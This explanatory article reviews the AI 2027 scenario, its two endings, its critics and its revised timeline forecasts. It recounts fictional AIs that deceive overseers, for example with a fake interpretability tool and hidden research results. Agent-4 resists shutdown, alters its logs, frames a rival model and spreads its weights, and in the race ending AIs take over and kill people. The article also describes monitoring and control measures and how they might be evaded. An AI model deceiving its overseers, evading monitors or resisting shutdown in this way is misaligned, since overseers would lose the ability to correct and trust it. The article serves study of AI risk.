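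In the story the bet succeeds, and Agent-5 works to win people's trust. It knows what evidence would alarm the Oversight Committee and makes sure none appears. For example, it builds a fake interpretability tool that gives accurate results in every test case but wrongly reports Agent-5's own thoughts as harmless. OpenBrain still monitors Agent-5 with older models, mostly Agent-2, which is far too weak for the job.

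The AI Futures Project chose to have Agent-5 rely on ordinary office politics and lobbying, which it does extremely well, rather than a power to talk anyone into anything. It gives better advice than anyone else, trades favours, and supplies arguments that it is safe, which many officials already believe. The project thinks the plot would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. That makes its success easier to believe, since the officials also worry about China and want to keep going. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, the President refuses. The project describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which people could have kept control.

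In 2028 America and China set up special economic zones where AIs direct the building of robot factories without the usual regulations. By the end of the year the factories produce a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity is used to build more. A car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year, and the AI Futures Project supposes that a fully robotic economy could reproduce itself at least that fast. In its scenario, growth speeds up by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or 32 times, which would shorten the doubling time from the human economy's 20 years or so to under eight months.

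Each country's AI also urges its own military to arm against the other country. In 2029 the AIs propose a treaty to end the standoff. Both countries will replace them with Consensus-1, a jointly designed model whose intended goal is for both nations to flourish, and will run it on new chips. The countries don't need to trust each other, because once 30% of a country's infrastructure runs Consensus-1, for instance, that country can't break the treaty without fighting that 30% as well as its rival. But the American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and Consensus-1 pursues a compromise between their goals rather than their owners'. At first it builds around people, but they eventually obstruct its construction, and in mid-2030 it kills almost all of them. Later it fills offices with human-like creatures that approve of everything it does, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

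Filan found it odd that an AI far better than people at everything in December 2027 would wait until 2030. Lifland replied that the AI would lose little by waiting. It is already confident that people won't take back control, and it wants to be extremely sure that its factories and power plants can keep running without them. He rejected the argument that it would hurry to reach distant galaxies, because a few years' delay would put only a tiny fraction of them out of reach. He also said that he and his coauthors hadn't thought much about the exact timing. The date matters little to the argument, because in their view people lose control at the end of 2027.

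Lifland was less sure that the AI would kill people at all. He put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%, and said many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. Sparing people would slow the AI's building work only slightly. It might spare them because it cared about them a very small amount, or because of acausal trade, in which it does what distant aliens would want, without any contact, because it expects them to return the favour. But it might also kill people because they posed a small risk to it or were a nuisance. The killing is therefore one of the less certain parts of the race ending, though any survivors would still have no control over their future.

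### If the committee votes to slow down

OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first but locks the shared memory bank, so the copies have to message each other in English. This makes it harder for them to agree on what to say while keeping up their old lies. Weaker models read all the messages, and the alignment team picks out lies and uses them to train a lie detector. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it about five times as much alignment expertise.

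The researchers take saved versions of Agent-4 from one week earlier, two weeks earlier and so on, isolate them, and ask each the same questions about its research. They all claim the work is too complicated for people to understand, an excuse each version can arrive at without communicating with the others. When pressed for details, they contradict each other. Using the lie detector as well, the researchers conclude that Agent-4 has mostly solved interpretability and hidden the results so that it could align Agent-5 to itself. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and restarts older models. Steven Veld's alternative scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), makes a different assumption about this shutdown.

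OpenBrain's next model, Safer-1, reasons in English instead of neuralese. OpenBrain doesn't train the reasoning to look good, since that could teach the model to disguise it. Paraphrasing software rewords the text to make hidden messages harder to send. Safer-1 gives a multiplier of only 20, compared with Agent-4's 70 by then. It is still misaligned, because its training rewards much the same behaviour as before, but people can read its reasoning and would notice any substantial plotting. According to a footnote, OpenBrain even uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, believing it can keep Agent-4 under control.

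Safer-1 gives the researchers a way to check their work. They try a training method, read the resulting model's thoughts, see which parts of the Spec it has taken on, and try again. They go through many misaligned models before one method succeeds. The AI Futures Project lists some techniques that might be part of it:

- limiting what the model knows about its situation during parts of training, so that it is less able to fake good behaviour;
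- having AIs debate each other, to reward true claims more reliably;
- attacking the model with tests designed to bring out bad behaviour;
- spending perhaps 40% of the computing budget on alignment training instead of 1%.

By January 2028 the result is Safer-2, an aligned model with readable thoughts that is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Researchers who keep changing the training until the thoughts look right may end up with a misaligned model whose thoughts hide the problem. Not training directly on the thoughts reduces this risk, but choosing between training methods by reading the thoughts brings some of it back.

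Safer-3 returns to a more advanced design like Agent-4's. People can't read its reasoning, but Safer-2 can, and from then on each model helps oversee the next. Safer-4, which is far better than people at everything, arrives in April 2028. AIs have written most of the tests and arguments for its safety. Some alignment researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind.

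OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the slowdown. To protect the project, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AGI projects of the five largest American rivals. Most of their computing power goes to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it won't accept a delay and relies on a quick fix that doesn't work.

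In July 2028 the Chinese model, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China. Safer-4 bargains for most of the resources in space and nearly complete freedom to act on Earth, and leaves the rest of space to DeepCent-2. It reports the whole deal to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. A jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, again enforces the deal, but this time one of the two sides is aligned. Robots and new medicines spread, and poverty disappears. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years, and elections follow. Countries join a world government that has the United Nations' name but is plainly under American control, and people begin to settle the solar system.

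| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 | Designs its successor | OpenBrain shuts it down |
| Later American models | Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4 | Safer-1, misaligned but readable, then aligned models |
| US–China deal | 2029, between two misaligned AIs | 2028, between an aligned and a misaligned AI |
| Control of the AIs | Passes to the AIs themselves | The Oversight Committee, at least at first |
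| People | Almost all dead in mid-2030 | Alive and mostly well off |

The committee now has 10 to 20 members, half of them technology executives and half officials, including the President. Every member can see the others' conversations with the AIs, which makes it hard to plot in private, and the committee gives both parties equal AI help in the 2028 election. The AI Futures Project does not expect this balance to last, because people will eventually realise how much power the committee has, and it will then have to give that power up or use it to end democracy. Members who want to share power could go to Congress or the press. Others may want to keep it, out of ambition or fear of what an honest AI would uncover about them. Alignment is solved in this ending, but the project considers both political outcomes plausible.

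The slowdown ending also depends on a lot of luck. The AI Futures Project calls its technical assumptions optimistic. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had tried for a while to write a version that would still go well if two or three months weren't enough to solve alignment, but they couldn't make the international politics of a longer delay seem realistic. "We barely got by," he said of the published version. The people in the story can't tell how close it was, because in both endings they trust a superintelligence based on safety arguments that AIs largely wrote.

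The authors have since proposed a different course. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that they want the United States and China to agree to a verified slowdown, with development spread over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Rodriguez and Cox describe the new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives in 2040. Before it came out, Filan suggested that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was realistic about governments and hopeful about alignment, and that the new scenario would be hopeful about governments and realistic about alignment, and Lifland agreed.

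## What the story depends on: speed, a single leader and unreadable reasoning

In the story, Agent-4 appears six months after OpenBrain automates coding, and the Oversight Committee votes on it a few weeks later. If the same progress took ten years, researchers would have time to study a model like Agent-4, and governments would have time to negotiate. AI 2027 forecasts separately when AI would automate coding and how long it would then take to reach superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task.

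### From longer coding tasks to automated coding

The first part extends a trend found by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR records or estimates how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in coding, and gives the same tasks to AIs. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. In the AXRP interview, Filan put the latest figure at about 14 hours, and Lifland thought it had been about two hours a year earlier. The authors also estimated what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers.

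They gave 45% weight to steady doubling, 45% to a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last, and 10% to slower growth. Lifland argues for the accelerating curve on the grounds that an AI that can do a 100-year task already has nearly all the planning and error-correcting skills it needs for a 500-year one, while going from one-minute to five-minute tasks takes many new skills. He also expects AI to eventually beat the best people at tasks of every length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling can't produce in a finite time.

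*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, argues that little justification was given for this curve and that it fits past data poorly. The original model made each doubling 10% shorter than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the first doubling takes five months. The next takes 4.5 months, the one after that about four, and the whole infinite series adds up to 5 ÷ 0.1 = 50 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, however long a horizon the job requires. Nobody has measured the 10% figure, and a small change to it can move the date by years. If each doubling were 5% shorter than the last, the horizon would become infinite after 100 months, and if each were 15% shorter, after about 33.

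Lifland told AXRP that titotal had made some good points and that the team had adjusted the model in response. He called the original 10% a crude choice with no range of uncertainty; the newer model includes one. But he kept the accelerating curve and now gives it 90% weight. He also rejected titotal's broader argument that this kind of forecasting has little value. When Filan suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045, Lifland said this was unavoidable until people agreed on which trend to extend.

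He described another error, which he didn't credit to titotal. In the original model, if AI doubled the speed of research, progress became twice as fast as before. But a company with such an AI has already made the easier discoveries, so people working without AI would also be progressing more slowly by then. Doubling that lower rate gives less than twice the old one. In 2025 the team moved its forecasts to later dates, and correcting this error was one of the main reasons.

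### From automated coding to superintelligence

AI 2027 sets its timeline from March to December 2027 by estimating how long human researchers would need for each remaining step without the new AIs, then dividing by the speedup the AIs would provide. Lifland recalled the first step as roughly three years of human work done at five times the speed, which comes to about seven months. Later steps are harder, but the speedup grows. For example, a step that would take people 20 years takes about ten months with a 25-fold speedup and about one month with a 250-fold speedup. Lifland considers the estimates of human research time the weakest part of the method, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone for them.

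In the newer model, progress instead accelerates if AI improvements speed up research faster than discoveries get harder. Suppose making AI software ten times as efficient makes research 10ᵐ times as productive, and the next tenfold gain requires 10ᵝ times as much accumulated research. If m is greater than β, each gain arrives sooner than the last, even with no new chips. The team estimates β from the history of AI since the early 2010s. It estimates m from surveys about how much better the best researchers are than typical ones at choosing experiments, and from how quickly AI has passed through the human range in other fields. Lifland said that almost nobody has publicly studied how fast AIs improve at choosing experiments, which is the rate that matters most.

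His median for the time from automated coding to superintelligence was two years, with an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. He quoted these forecasts in an interview published in August 2026, but they date from before April. The story takes nine months, well under half his median. That would still be plausible on his view, but it isn't his best guess.

### How the dates have moved

The team now tracks the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach than the original forecast's superhuman coder, for which Lifland's median estimate had been 2030.

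| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April figures come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. The uncertainty around the medians is large. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland in August gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

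The forecasts then changed sharply in November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher, roughly the story's Agent-4, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though any figure from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress 1.7 times, which put reality five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's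 version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) wrote that simply extending the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions, many of them sceptical. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

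Outsiders can't fully check the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. One alternative explanation is that Anthropic gave its researchers more chips for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, cites a model in which doubling the computing power for experiments relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI. He thinks a company whose researchers had become more productive would obviously give them more chips.

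He also doubts the staff polls in which Anthropic employees reported working up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that even a speedup of 7 would mean Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. Asked a similar question, OpenAI's researchers would typically give up 40% of their headcount to keep the newest models, which he converts to a speedup of about 1.3. But they were comparing those models with GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, rather than with no AI, so 1.3 leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. The true speedup probably lies between the OpenAI and Anthropic figures.

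Tadepalli's most important objection concerns the last part of the takeoff. METR studied how fast AI research was going at one company, but not whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Excelling at other work may require data from outside AI, which companies can collect only slowly. The first half of the story, in which AI speeds up its own development, therefore has much better support than it had in April 2025, but the jump from Agent-4 to a superintelligence that outclasses every general and diplomat is still mostly an assumption.

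### Society's pace and defences

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that change will come more slowly. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and reorganise work around it. In their view, an invention affects the world only after people build applications and organisations learn to use them, which happens slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to keep control over how much power AI systems have, even as the systems become more capable.

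The story avoids much of this delay because Agent-4 only needs one AI company to trust it with research, and then a few senior officials to take its successor's advice. It does not need hospitals or schools to adopt it. The objection applies more strongly to the robot economy of 2028, which depends on two governments suspending ordinary regulation because each fears the other.

Narayanan and Kapoor later wrote a statement of common ground with several of the scenario's authors, which *Asterisk* magazine published in November 2025. Both sides agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until someone built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AIs should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagree mainly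 about whether strong AGI is likely to come soon, so the evidence from Anthropic is directly relevant to their dispute.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted much more of the story for the sake of argument. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he objected that the AI's means of attack become superhuman in the scenario while everyone else's defences barely improve. By the time the AI releases its biological weapon in 2030, the story's world has had years of extraordinary medical and industrial progress. Buterin argued that people could have used it to filter indoor air, detect new pathogens early and fix flaws in their software.

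Lifland's comments on AXRP offer a reply to Buterin. AI 2027 uses a biological weapon as one specific mechanism, but Lifland and his co-authors consider the outcome overdetermined once misaligned AIs run everything and everyone defers to them. In the race ending, those AIs would also design the air filters and write the security software. Buterin's point is stronger in a world where the defenders have capable AIs they can trust, but the story mostly rules that out by putting one company far ahead.

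Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes some of the story's details in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), but he considers the danger about as great as the scenario's authors do.

### A single leader

Lifland told AXRP that a close race now looks more likely than the story's single leader. When he and his co-authors began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed that one company would stay ahead. The gap was closing before they published, but changing the story to match would have affected the whole plot. He thinks they could have foreseen this, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more computing power than anyone else, and several companies were going to have plenty of it.

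Tadepalli points out that by late 2026 Google DeepMind, which he and others had written off, had caught up on public benchmarks. He takes this as evidence that better internal AIs don't yet give a company an unbeatable lead, though he thinks DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind.

Rivals make Agent-4's plan of staying inside OpenBrain less rewarding. Filan suggested that if three companies were level, each one's AI might influence a third of the government, or have a one-in-three chance of becoming the government's favourite. Lifland leaned towards the second, because he expects officials to settle on one company. He also thinks a small lead could become decisive during a fast takeoff, because a company with better AIs could get more from each chip and so could afford to buy chips from its competitors.

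Rival companies don't necessarily make escape more attractive to Agent-4, since people could use those companies' AIs to hunt for it. Lifland thinks Agent-4's best choice depends on whether those AIs are aligned and can prove that Agent-4 isn't. If so, escape may be its best remaining option; otherwise, it probably does better by gaining control of its own company and bargaining later.

Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* explores a version of the first case. OpenBrain has two American competitors, each only a month behind, and Agent-4 doesn't accept being shut down. It keeps escape as a last resort, for much the same reasons as in the original story. Instead, it uses its role in OpenBrain's cybersecurity to let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. At DeepCent, the copy allies with the company's own misaligned model.

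The US President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3, the model built by OpenBrain's strongest rival, to test each other. Elara-3 becomes increasingly confident that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous. The President has Agent-4 shut down anyway. Agent-4 then gets its weights spread across the internet and contacts the leaders of several dozen countries, claiming that America shut it down because it refused to serve American dominance.

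A close race therefore gives people an independent AI that is nearly as capable as the suspect and can investigate it, which OpenBrain lacks in the original story. It also gives the suspect more places to go. Veld changed other things too, including making alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent, so we can't tell from the scenario what competition would do by itself.

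### Unreadable reasoning

Agent-4 thinks in neuralese, so its supervisors can't simply read its plans. The AI Futures Project acknowledges in the scenario that if the first AIs to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily, and the story would be importantly different and more hopeful. It adds that companies could lose this advantage even without neuralese, for example by training the written reasoning to look good.

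At least some frontier models still reasoned in readable language in 2026. For example, UK AISI's researchers could follow the bad arguments that led Mythos 5 to conclude that its targets were simulated. But readable reasoning can be incomplete. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned this only about a quarter of the time.

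A model can use a hint without writing anything down, because doing so takes little thought. But sabotaging a long research project takes many steps, and a model without neuralese would probably have to write some of them down. So monitoring should work better against a complicated plot like Agent-4's than the hint experiment suggests, as long as the model hasn't learned to disguise its reasoning.

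Competition could end this arrangement. In Veld's scenario, Elaris Labs, the company behind Elara-3, sticks with readable text because it makes bad behaviour easier to catch. Readable text is also less efficient, and by August 2027 the company has fallen so far behind that it switches to neuralese as well.

People might then have to read the vectors themselves. OpenBrain's probes do this only crudely, and they raise suspicions about Agent-4 without settling them. A translator that turned the model's internal activity into text would give investigators more evidence, since they could compare the text with what the model did. The translator would need to be very reliable to catch an AI that had studied its own workings and knew how the translator worked.

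### The forecast's record so far

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's first year with actual events. They found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by category, gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though they considered this a worse indicator.

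At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, before adjusting for slower growth in computing power and staff or for AI speeding up the research. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their estimate of the pace to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%. In February, the speedup that AI gives to research was one of the story's worst predictions, at 17% of the expected level. By November, the authors judged that reality had moved ahead of the story on this measure.

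These grades cover only AI capabilities, companies' money and computing power, and the speed of research. A company could match the story's schedule exactly and still end up with a model that follows its Spec, so even a perfect score would not show that training produces goals like Agent-4's.
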